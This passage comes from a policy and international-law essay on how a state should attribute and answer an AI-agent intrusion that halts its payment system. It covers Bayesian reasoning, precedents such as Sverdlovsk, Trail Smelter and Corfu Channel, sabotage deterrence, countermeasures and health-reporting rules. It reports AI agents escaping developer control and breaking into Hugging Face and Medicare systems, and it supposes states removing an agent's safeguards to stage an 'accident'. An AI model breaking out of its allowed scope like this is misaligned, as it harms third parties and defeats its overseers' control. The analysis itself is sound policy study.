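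The results also depend on the priors. In a bitter dispute, A's analysts might start with a 30 percent probability of an attack and 40 percent of an accident. Disclosure would then lower the probability of an attack to about 5 percent, while silence about an incident involving a strategic target would raise it to 71 percent. Two groups of honest analysts with different priors could therefore interpret the same silence differently and disagree about whether their country was probably under attack.

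Silence in the first days is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. OpenAI did not notice for days that its own agents were inside Hugging Face, and a government in B would have known even less. Raising the guessed likelihood of silence and a strategic target after an accident from 0.05 to 0.1 reverses the order, making an accident 46 percent likely and an attack 31 percent.

Analysts can also mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. B's silence, its missing logs and its failure to help may all result from one nervous official's decision to wait for instructions. If analysts multiplied a separate likelihood for each, they would be treating the three as independent and would make an attack look far more likely than the evidence supports.

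### Whether leniency gives attackers an alibi

If governments forgive accidents, a state that has ordered an attack has a reason to call it one. The argument against leniency runs as follows:

1. States respond more mildly to accidents than to attacks.
2. An attacker can claim that its attack was an accident.
3. The victim cannot tell the false claim from a true one.
4. Leniency will therefore lead to more attacks.

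Some evidence suggests that states respond more mildly to accidents. Australia did not treat the Medicare access as a hostile act. Johansmeyer found no meaningful public response to NotPetya from victims outside the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, though he puts this down to the modest losses. He may understate the response, since the United States imposed sanctions over the attack. Its charges against the six Russian officers in the Olympic Destroyer case also covered NotPetya, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

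Attackers can blame a break-in on a runaway AI agent, and the claim has become easier to believe. Before 2026, a government that said this would have sounded desperate, but now it could cite OpenAI and Anthropic in support.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the victim cannot tell an accident from an attack. B loses nothing by saying that nobody meant any harm, so A should give that statement alone almost no weight. A should give more weight to cooperation that an attacker would be less willing to offer. B could stop the agents immediately, hand over complete logs, let A's experts examine the firm's computers and pay for the damage. An innocent government would lose some secrets and money by doing this. An attacker would also give up whatever it hoped to gain by letting the agents continue, and it would risk exposure, because forged logs would have to match the records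 of A, the cloud provider and the network companies. In the worked example, these additional losses and risks would keep the attacker's likelihood near 0.05 instead of 0.4.

Even if B makes real sacrifices to cooperate, that does not always show the incident was an accident. An attacker that wanted only a day of chaos, or copies of some files, would already have succeeded and could help the next morning. An attacker could also arrange a genuine accident. Officials in B might give a capable agent a harmless task, remove its safeguards and place it where it is likely to break into A's networks. The logs would be authentic and the written instructions innocent, and the intent would lie in the choice to leave the safeguards off. Such a plan gives the attacker little control over what the agent hits, so it is better suited to causing general disruption than to halting a payment system on a particular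 morning. A might recognise the plan only after several "accidents" that all harmed A.

Even where the deception would work, leniency might not lead to many more attacks. States can already disguise attacks as the work of criminals, as NotPetya's operators tried to do. Treating accidents as attacks would also give an honest developer or government a strong reason to stay silent, and A would lose the disclosure that best distinguishes the two. A sensible policy would make leniency depend on what B does after the incident. If B calls the incident an accident but refuses to stop the agents, A has no reason to be lenient.

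### Sverdlovsk: an accident that looked like something else

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a false explanation that convinced competent scientists for years. American intelligence agencies came to believe that a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 had accidentally released spores into the air. Satellite images and intercepts from that spring had shown signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified files (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The deaths were all in the Soviet Union, so no foreign government had to decide whether it was under attack. Even so, the outbreak worsened relations between the superpowers, and Washington used it as evidence that Moscow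 was violating the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to look at the evidence, and he was not persuaded. Most of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, with 64 deaths. The high share of intestinal cases fitted the story about the meat. Anthrax was also common among animals in the region, and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. By then the Soviet Union had sent experts and shown autopsy data, but it had never let independent investigators into the city.

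In February 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told President George Bush that an accident at a biological weapons facility had caused the outbreak. Meselson and his colleagues were able to visit that June and again in August 1993. Local doctors told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with relatives and a list of the dead that the government had used to compensate families.

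*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them fell in a narrow zone, about four kilometres long, that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line. Five of the patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the area, but had attended a course that began on 2 April at an army base next to Compound 19. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day and hardly ever for the rest of the month. The article appeared fifteen years after the outbreak, and former members of the Soviet biological weapons programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

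The Soviet government lied about an accident because the truth would have exposed a banned weapons programme. B might stay silent for a similar reason if the firm's agents belonged to a secret military project, and A would then be wrong to infer from its silence that B had ordered the halt. Yeltsin, who was the local party chief in 1979, believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him too. A sincere denial from B's leader may therefore reflect only what B's agencies have told that leader.

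The case supports the test of costly cooperation, but it also shows that a small concession can mislead. Sending two doctors with selected data was enough to persuade a leading expert, though the question was settled only by a much larger concession, access to the city. The weather data were especially valuable because Meselson's team got them from an archive in Colorado, where no Soviet official could have altered them. The nearest equivalent for an AI incident is a record that neither A nor B controls, such as a foreign network company's log of when and where the agents' traffic passed.

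The investigation left some questions open. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the facility had released a gram of spores at most, an amount consistent with permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought it had released pounds, which would suggest production for war. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a Russian general, said he had run a computer analysis of three explanations: a fault at the institute, a natural epidemic, and a "diversion" (sabotage) meant to compromise the institute. He said sabotage had scored highest.

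### When states expect to sabotage one another

A claim like Yevstigneyev's would be easier to believe if states routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects them to. Its premise is that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field) could dominate all others. Rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, so they would disable any project that seemed close to success, at first with cyberattacks and possibly with missiles. If every state expects this, each has a reason not to race ahead. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

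RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to reach a similar expectation. It models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. This result follows from the payoffs the model assumes, so it is not evidence that either government sees the payoffs that way.

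Critics doubt that the standoff would hold. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual, hard to see from outside and has no obvious point at which a rival should act. They also expect attribution to get harder, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical false alarm in which China stockpiles advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and responds with sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat works only while security at AI projects is strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. Mazarr, in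 *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that much of this danger comes from the AI race and would exist without their proposals. They recommend that states discuss red lines, agree on ways to verify them and start with mild forms of sabotage. On attribution, they argue that the threat of sabotage deters a developer even if nobody can prove who carried it out, because the project fails either way.

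That may be right about deterrence, but it makes things worse for state A. If sabotage works even when no one claims it, C has no reason to admit to it, and A may suffer the consequences of a struggle between B and C that it knows nothing about. C might only have wanted to spoil the firm's research, for instance by corrupting the software that supervises its agents, without considering A's payment system. Expecting sabotage would also change the priors of A's analysts. Suppose they raise the prior probability of sabotage from 5 to 20 percent and lower that of an accident from 60 to 45. After prompt disclosure by B, the probability of sabotage would then be 12.5 percent instead of 2.7. B could also blame C for every failure of its own companies, sometimes correctly.

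An accident could provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even allies would be gravely concerned about a state whose AI systems design their successors with little supervision, partly because people might lose control of the result. If A took the halted payments as a sign that B was running such a project, A might decide to disable it. B would then be deliberately attacked over an accident it might not have known about.

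### A third party that wants a war

C may also want A and B to fight. Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a smaller nuclear power deliberately sets off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union and remains unharmed itself. This never happened. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, argues that AI and cyber tools make it more plausible, because a third party no longer needs its own nuclear weapons and only has to corrupt the information that two nuclear states rely on.

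Johnson describes several fictional scenarios. In one, which he calls a double-sided attack, a group deceives two states at once, so that each thinks the other is responsible and one strikes first. In another, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's generals planning a surprise attack, and leaks it into the AI systems that a third country uses to analyse intelligence. His one real example is much milder. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that his country had them too. The Israeli defence ministry said the report was false, and nothing further happened.

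The scenarios show that such a provocation is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. The 2016 story was discredited as soon as the supposed aggressor denied it. Johnson argues more convincingly that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about their opponent and are then less likely to insist on careful attribution. A provocateur would therefore act when A and B are already quarrelling, as they are in the invented case.

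C needs A to blame B, so it will probably leave an easy trail to B, whereas a government that attacks usually tries to hide its part. An easy trail is therefore some evidence against an attack by B, but it does not distinguish sabotage from an accident, because an agent that has strayed from its task may not hide its tracks either. C also needs A and B not to talk. If they compare records, they may find that nobody at the firm sent one of the agents' instructions, or that somebody broke into the firm's systems the week before. In one of Johnson's scenarios, the falsely accused state may likewise be able to calm the other through formal or private channels.

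B's government would have to ask for that comparison while A's public was blaming it for unpaid wages. A's government would have to show B which parts of A's payment system the agents had reached. Either government could reasonably fear that it was giving an enemy useful information.

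## What a state answers for under international law

To hold state B responsible for the halted payments, state A has to show that the conduct was B's own and that it breached an obligation B owed to A. It is not enough that the commands came from machines in B. This test comes from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of 59 articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Although the articles are not a treaty, courts and governments accept most of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider themselves legally bound. Intent matters only where the obligation requires it, so A can answer some of the legal questions before it knows whether it faces an accident or an attack.

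### When a private firm's conduct becomes the state's

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does, whether it is a ministry, an army or an intelligence service, counts as an act of the state. Article 7 extends the rule to officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders. If B's military cyber command ran the agents, A would not have to prove that anybody ordered the halt. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* makes this point against the many writers who apply Article 8, a test that is much harder to meet and is meant for private parties. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* agrees, and adds that autonomy mainly complicates the responsibility of individuals, such as the commander who deployed the system.

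Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied a strict test of control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped choose their targets, but the court held that the rebels' abuses were not American acts because the United States had not had "effective control" of the particular operations. In the *Tadić* case of 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control" of an armed group, but the commission's commentary follows the ICJ.

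A private developer's runaway agent normally falls outside both articles. Nobody in government told the firm to break into anything, and usually nobody at the firm told the agent to. Licensing the firm, subsidising it or buying its products does not give a government control over a particular operation. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* noted that nobody had suggested Washington ordered the Medicare intrusion, so the intrusion was not an act of the United States, even though an American company's system carried it out. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* describes agents' actions in general as not directly attributable to a state. That is right for a private firm's agents, but the claim is too broad because it also covers an army's.

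Attribution is harder when a state uses contractors. Suppose B hired the firm to run agents against C's networks, and some of the agents strayed into A's clearing system. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state that gives lawful instructions to private parties does not generally take on the risk that the instructions will be carried out unlawfully. Attribution depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The commentary was written with disobedient people in mind, and A and B could each argue plausibly from it. The question is becoming practical. A Just Security article of August 2026 on AI in government cyber operations warned that losing control of agents sent against real targets could be far more dangerous than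 the Hugging Face break-in.

B could also become responsible afterwards. Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the ICJ held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Approval alone is not enough. But if B's president called the halt a deserved lesson and ordered the firm to leave the agents running, B would probably be responsible for the agents' conduct, even though it began as an accident.

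The halt is B's act if it was an attack, but not if it was an accident. An attack is attributable to B under Article 4 if B's own officers ran the agents, or under Article 8 if they instructed the firm. A would have difficulty proving that instruction.

### What B owes if the firm acted alone

A state can also break the law by failing to deal with what private parties do on its territory. Lawyers trace this duty of due diligence to two old cases.

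A private smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphur fumes over the border into Washington State, where they damaged crops and trees. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible, even though nobody had meant to harm the farmers, and ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. The tribunal limited this responsibility to cases of "serious consequence" in which "clear and convincing evidence" established the injury.

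In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never found out who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. It did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the waters. But it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, including Albania's close watch on the channel, since a victim can hardly gather direct proof inside another state. A would need the same latitude to show what B's officials knew about the firm's agents.

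The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies the duty to cyberspace in its Rules 6 and 7. Under these rules, a state must take all feasible measures to end cyber operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, convened the experts who wrote the manual. The manual is not binding, but governments often draw on it. The centre's online guide, *Due diligence*, treats the duty as existing law and collects governments' statements about it.

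The UN version is weaker. In 2015 a group of governmental experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. One asks states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber operations. Another asks them to respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious cyber attack. Under a follow-up report in 2021, notifying a state about such activity does not in itself imply that the state is responsible, so A can ask B to act without accusing it of anything.

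### The states that doubt it

Australia, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the African Union are among those that consider due diligence binding in cyberspace. Five governments have expressed doubts or denied it:

- **Argentina** told a UN working group in 2020 that there was no such obligation in cyber security.
- **Israel** argues that the duty grew up in environmental law, where a state can oversee a polluting power plant, and does not transfer easily to networks that are mostly private.
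- **New Zealand** is "not yet convinced". If the duty exists, it thinks only actual knowledge should trigger it.
- **The United Kingdom** reasons that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they already considered it law.
- **The United States** has not found enough state practice to support a general obligation.

Canada is still studying the matter, and Singapore has asked for more clarity. Scholars also disagree. Kenny (2023) argues that due diligence exists only as part of specific rules, such as those on pollution, and that nobody can derive a general cyber duty from it.

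The American position matters most for incidents like those of 2026. It is less negative than it first appears, because the United States also says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address" it. China has said that no state "shall knowingly allow" its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security. If A notified either government, A could quote that government's own statement. The legal dispute would begin if the government then did nothing, because A may take countermeasures only in response to the breach of a binding duty.

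### Whether the duty covers accidents

Many of these statements fit a runaway agent badly. New Zealand and Canada refer to "malicious" activity, and the UN norm refers to internationally wrongful acts, which as a rule only states can commit. Neither term fits a firm's agent that enters a payment system without anyone intending it to. The CCDCOE guide covers some of these cases because it includes private operations that have serious consequences. Costa Rica goes further by recognising, in addition to the Corfu Channel duty, a separate duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, whether or not the activity that causes it is lawful. It applies this duty to non-physical harm done through computers too. According to Just Security, the duty "arguably" covers an agent's malfunction as well as its misuse.

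Trail Smelter is the better precedent for an accident because the smelter was a lawful business with a harmful by-product. But its fumes were continuous and well known, whereas a government may learn of an AI agent's escape only after the harm is done.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people's lives even from natural disasters, so the duty is not limited to threats from people and would cover a rogue AI system. The article relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to extend this duty to people abroad. The European court refused to do so in 2024, when young people in Portugal complained about other countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The duty also concerns threats to life, which a halt in payments would pose only indirectly.

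### What a state that knows would have to do

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so B has to make a reasonable effort within its means but does not breach the duty if the effort fails. It need not monitor every network in the country. Governments that accept the duty differ on the details. Austria regards informing the injured state as the minimum. Italy thinks a state should share information but sees no general obligation to do so. Switzerland wants the state to help trace the incident, and the Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down the servers before anyone has established whether a state was behind the attack. In the invented case, B would at least have to contact the firm and the data centre promptly, use its legal powers to have the agents stopped, and tell A what it had found.

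None of this applies until B knows, or on the wider view should have known. Stone (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI was responsible for telling the Australian government about the Medicare access once the company found out, but international law does not impose that duty on a company. Nothing published suggests that the US government knew during the month OpenAI kept silent, so the United States probably had no duty to tell Australia either. The FBI, however, learned of the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI did, so if the victim had been foreign, the United States would have had actual knowledge from that day. It would also have had the means to act, because the agents' models never left OpenAI's computers (Foundation for American Innovation, *On the Loose*, 2026).

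Domestic reporting laws could change what a state is considered to know. Article 4 treats the organs of a country's territorial units as organs of the state, so a report to California's Office of Emergency Services would arguably give the United States knowledge in the legal sense. The wider "should have known" standard is also becoming easier to meet. Norway would apply it where a state would have noticed the activity in the normal course of events. After the summer of 2026, a government that hosts a leading developer can hardly claim it could not foresee that agents might escape a test, although awareness of a general risk does not amount to knowledge of a particular escape.

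If B did everything reasonable and the agents ruined A's banks anyway, A would have no claim against B for a wrongful act. Space law is stricter, because under a 1972 convention a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage it does on the ground, regardless of fault. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite came down over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. No treaty of this kind exists for AI, so A's banks would have to sue the firm. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) finds that even private liability for the Hugging Face incident raises many problems.

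### What A may lawfully do

| Response | Condition | If the halt was an accident | If B attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | None | Lawful, and A can ask for help in the same message | Lawful |
| Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as expelling diplomats | It must not break a treaty or other obligation | Lawful, though it punishes a government that may be looking for the fault | Lawful |
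| Countermeasure | B has committed a wrongful act and A has called on it to comply | Only if B has breached due diligence | Lawful, in answer to the attack itself |
| Necessity | The act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril | Possible, even if B has done nothing wrong | Possible, but a countermeasure is easier to justify |
| Self-defence | An armed attack has occurred, and force is necessary and proportionate | Almost certainly unlawful | Lawful only if the halt is grave enough |

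As a countermeasure, A might freeze B's state assets in breach of a treaty, or enter the data centre's network and disable the agents. Under Articles 49 to 54, the measure must aim at making B comply, be proportionate to the injury and not involve force. A must be able to undo it as far as possible, and must end it once B complies. A should announce it beforehand and offer to negotiate, unless it must act urgently to preserve its rights.

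France, Denmark and Switzerland accept countermeasures against a state that neglects due diligence. That would let A act without proving who sent the agents, as long as it could prove that B knew and did nothing. A state that denies that this duty exists would call the same measure unlawful. According to the commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If A disabled the firm's machines and later learned that C had tampered with them and B had known nothing, A would itself have broken international law.

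It is unsettled whether A would even need a justification for entering the network. Governments have not agreed on when a remote cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that such operations can break. On that view, A might be free to shut down a few machines in B, and B's agents might have been free to enter A's systems, as long as neither intrusion amounted to coercion or force.

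### The plea of necessity

Necessity fits an active runaway agent better than the other pleas, because it doesn't depend on anyone's guilt. The commission's own example is an accident in March 1967, when the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn what was left on board, and no state protested.

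Article 25 makes the plea of necessity hard to use. A's payment system is probably an essential interest, and days without wages are a grave peril. But shutting down the machines in B must be the only way to protect the payment system. The plea fails if A can cut the clearing system's outside connections, or if A can reach B and B agrees to act. The shutdown must also not seriously impair an essential interest of B, which it might if the same data centre runs B's hospitals. B could also argue that A contributed to the situation by leaving its clearing system poorly protected. Even if the plea succeeded, A might owe compensation for the damage.

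Necessity would not cover a search for evidence. Three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy swept Albania's waters for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to secure proof. The ICJ unanimously held that this violated Albanian sovereignty, although it treated Albania's failures as a mitigating circumstance. Under this precedent, A should not copy the firm's logs while disabling the agents.

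### Whether unintended harm can be an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects.

A halt in payments may not qualify as a use of force even if B ordered it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) finds that a growing number of states would count a cyber operation as force if it disables computer systems or deletes data on a scale comparable to a physical attack. Norway goes further and includes digital sabotage of a country's banking system that causes widespread economic effects. Buchan thinks that including purely economic harm makes the prohibition too broad, because it is aimed at violence. A would have a stronger case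 if the agents had wrecked the clearing system's computers than if they had only delayed it.

Most writers think that a state uses force unlawfully only if it has a hostile intent towards the state it hits. On this view, B would not breach Article 2(4) if a military AI agent it sent to spy on A crippled a power grid by mistake. Buchan would instead hold the deploying state responsible for any forcible effects its conduct caused, whatever it intended, and he treats foreseeability as part of causation. He argues that requiring hostile intent would let states escape responsibility whenever their AI systems hit something unexpected, and that victims would have to prove what a foreign government intended.

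The precedents do not settle the dispute. In May 1999 an American aircraft using outdated maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Supporters of the intent requirement stress that China did not accuse the United States of breaching the prohibition on force. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". After the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran maintained that the act would have been unlawful even if the crew had misidentified the plane. The United States suggested that an honest mistake might excuse the shooting, and several other governments seemed to agree. Buchan's best evidence is that none of the recent government statements on cyber operations makes intent a condition. But those governments were probably thinking of deliberate operations, so the omission is weak evidence of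 their views on runaway agents.

Self-defence requires more than a breach of Article 2(4). In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ gave weight to the lack of proof that a mine had been laid to harm American ships. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that intent was irrelevant and only scale and effects counted, but they saw the necessity requirement as a serious obstacle to a forcible response. If B did not intend the harm and is willing to stop it, A has no need to use force. An honest explanation from B, backed by cooperation that is burdensome to B, could therefore remove both A's legal case for force and its motive for using it.

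All of this assumes that B's government ran the agents. If the private firm lost control of them, B used no force at all.

Some recent writing treats AI agents as a deeper challenge to the law. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* asserts that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. This overstates the problem because attribution under Article 4 depends on whose organ acted, and due diligence depends on what the state knew. The International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes a gradual shift towards judging cyber operations by effects, causation and foreseeability. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* finds the core legal issues familiar but predicts more violations because AI systems are more likely to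 have unintended effects.

### Whether "unable or unwilling" could reach a data centre

Some states claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country if that country is unable or unwilling to stop the group's attacks. Supporters cited this right to justify the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. A majority of the Tallinn experts would extend it to large cyberattacks by private groups. France rejects this and holds that a state's failure or inability to stop such groups does not create an exception to the ban on force.

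Under the attack explanation, A would not need the doctrine, because B itself would be the attacker. Under the accident explanation, A would have to extend it well beyond its usual use, because the states that rely on it have had in mind groups that choose to attack and will do so again, and the firm in B did not choose to attack. A would still have to show an armed attack, and one day's silence from B would not prove that it was unwilling to act. The classic standard for such cases comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces crossed into the United States and burned the steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, said Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". A has a choice of means as long as the firm or the cloud provider can still switch off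 the machines.

The laws of war would restrict a strike further. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that a data centre counts as civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. A data centre that serves an army usually serves civilians too, so the attacker must weigh the harm to them and look for less destructive means. If the agents had already copied themselves to machines elsewhere, destroying the building would not stop them, and A could not plausibly call the strike necessary.

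## What disease and nuclear accident reporting show about telling other states

Customary law gives state A at best a disputed right to hear from state B about AI agents that have escaped a firm's control. Governments have agreed on much clearer duties for two other dangers that cross borders. The International Health Regulations require them to report disease outbreaks, and a 1986 convention requires them to report nuclear accidents. Each set of rules took its present form after a disaster that a government had at first kept quiet about.

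### The health regulations step by step

The World Health Organization (WHO) first adopted the International Health Regulations in 1969. They originally covered six diseases, but after 1981 only cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. The 2005 revision, in force since 2007, covers any event that could become an international emergency, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. A government can therefore report an outbreak before it knows whether anyone is to blame. The regulations bound 196 countries when states amended them in 2024.

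The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Assessment.** Once national authorities hear of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it with the "decision instrument", a flow chart in Annex 2.
2. **Diseases always notified.** A single case of smallpox, polio from wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype or SARS is enough.
3. **Everything else.** The flow chart asks whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two "yes" answers require a notification. Some diseases, such as cholera and Ebola, must always go through these questions.
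4. **Notification.** The state has 24 hours after the assessment to tell the WHO through an office that is reachable at all times. It must then keep sending details such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.
5. **Unofficial reports.** The WHO may use news stories, tips and other governments' information. It must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the state refuses to cooperate, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows when the risk justifies it.
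6. **Declaration.** The WHO's director-general, advised by a committee of experts, decides whether the event is an emergency and recommends what other states should do.

States must also report evidence of a risk abroad within 24 hours, for example when an infected traveller arrives. The WHO can therefore learn of the risk from an affected state and need not rely on the state of origin.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority that coordinates its compliance. They also set up a committee of states to help with implementation, but it cannot punish anyone. The reporting deadlines stayed the same. In 2022 the United States had proposed letting the WHO act on unofficial reports without first consulting the state concerned. Other governments did not accept the proposal, and in July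 2025 the United States rejected all the amendments.

### SARS, COVID-19 and Omicron

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. China gave the WHO its first official report on 11 February 2003, 87 days later, after the organisation had heard rumours of a deadly outbreak. The old regulations did not oblige China to report the disease, because it was new. Ten days after the report, a doctor from the region infected other guests at a hotel in Hong Kong, and they took the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Officials in Beijing kept understating the number of cases until April, when a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, contradicted them in the press. SARS killed 774 people and was the main reason that governments finished revising the regulations in 2005.

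COVID-19 tested the new rules. The earliest patient in China's official records fell ill on 8 December 2019. On 31 December the health commission in Wuhan published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, and WHO staff found it online. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, somewhat later than the regulations allow but far quicker than with SARS. The 48 hours for assessment start only when national authorities hear of an event, so China may have come close to meeting the notification deadline even though doctors in Wuhan had raised the alarm days earlier.

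The more damaging delays came afterwards. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 5 January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai team released it through an Australian colleague. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Police had also reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned colleagues. A deadline for the first message did little to speed up the release of the information other countries needed most.

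South Africa followed the regulations when it reported a new coronavirus variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, fifteen days after the earliest confirmed sample was taken. Its scientists described the variant publicly the next day, and Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa that evening. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November and advised against travel bans, but the European Union and the United States also imposed them. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing the country for good genetic sequencing. A few days later, Dutch health officials found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

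### Why the reporting state pays

Travel bans hurt the country that reports a disease, while every other country benefits from the warning. The International Health Regulations try to limit this harm. A state may go beyond the WHO's recommendations only on scientific grounds, and must explain itself within 48 hours if it seriously disrupts travel or trade. But the WHO cannot penalise states that ignore these rules, and many do. Rhymer and Speare (2017) found that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded the WHO's travel recommendations during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016.

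A simple model shows when it pays to report. Let *R* be the cost of the restrictions that follow a report, *H* the value of the help that comes with it, *p* the chance that others would find out anyway, and *S* the extra cost of being caught hiding something. Reporting costs *R* − *H*, and silence costs *p* × (*R* + *S*) on average. A government that looks only at its own costs will report if

*R* − *H* < *p* × (*R* + *S*).

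Suppose *R* is 10, *H* is 2 and *S* is 5. A state then loses 8 by reporting and expects to lose 15*p* by staying silent, so reporting is the better choice if the chance of discovery, *p*, is above 53 percent. A contagious virus is almost certain to be discovered, though a government may still hope to contain the outbreak before anyone notices. South Africa's scientists were also used to sharing their results openly, which gave them a reason to report that the model leaves out.

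Other evidence on compliance is mixed. By 2014, only about a third of countries had told the WHO that they had the surveillance and response capacities the regulations require, so some late reports are probably due to weak laboratories rather than concealment. Chan and colleagues (2010) found that the time taken to discover outbreaks fell between 1996 and 2009, but the internet spread over the same years, so it is hard to credit the regulations. The WHO says that more than 60 percent of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. Its right to use those sources has probably done more to prompt early reports than the duty to notify, because a government that expects the WHO to ask about an outbreak has less to gain from waiting.

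### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

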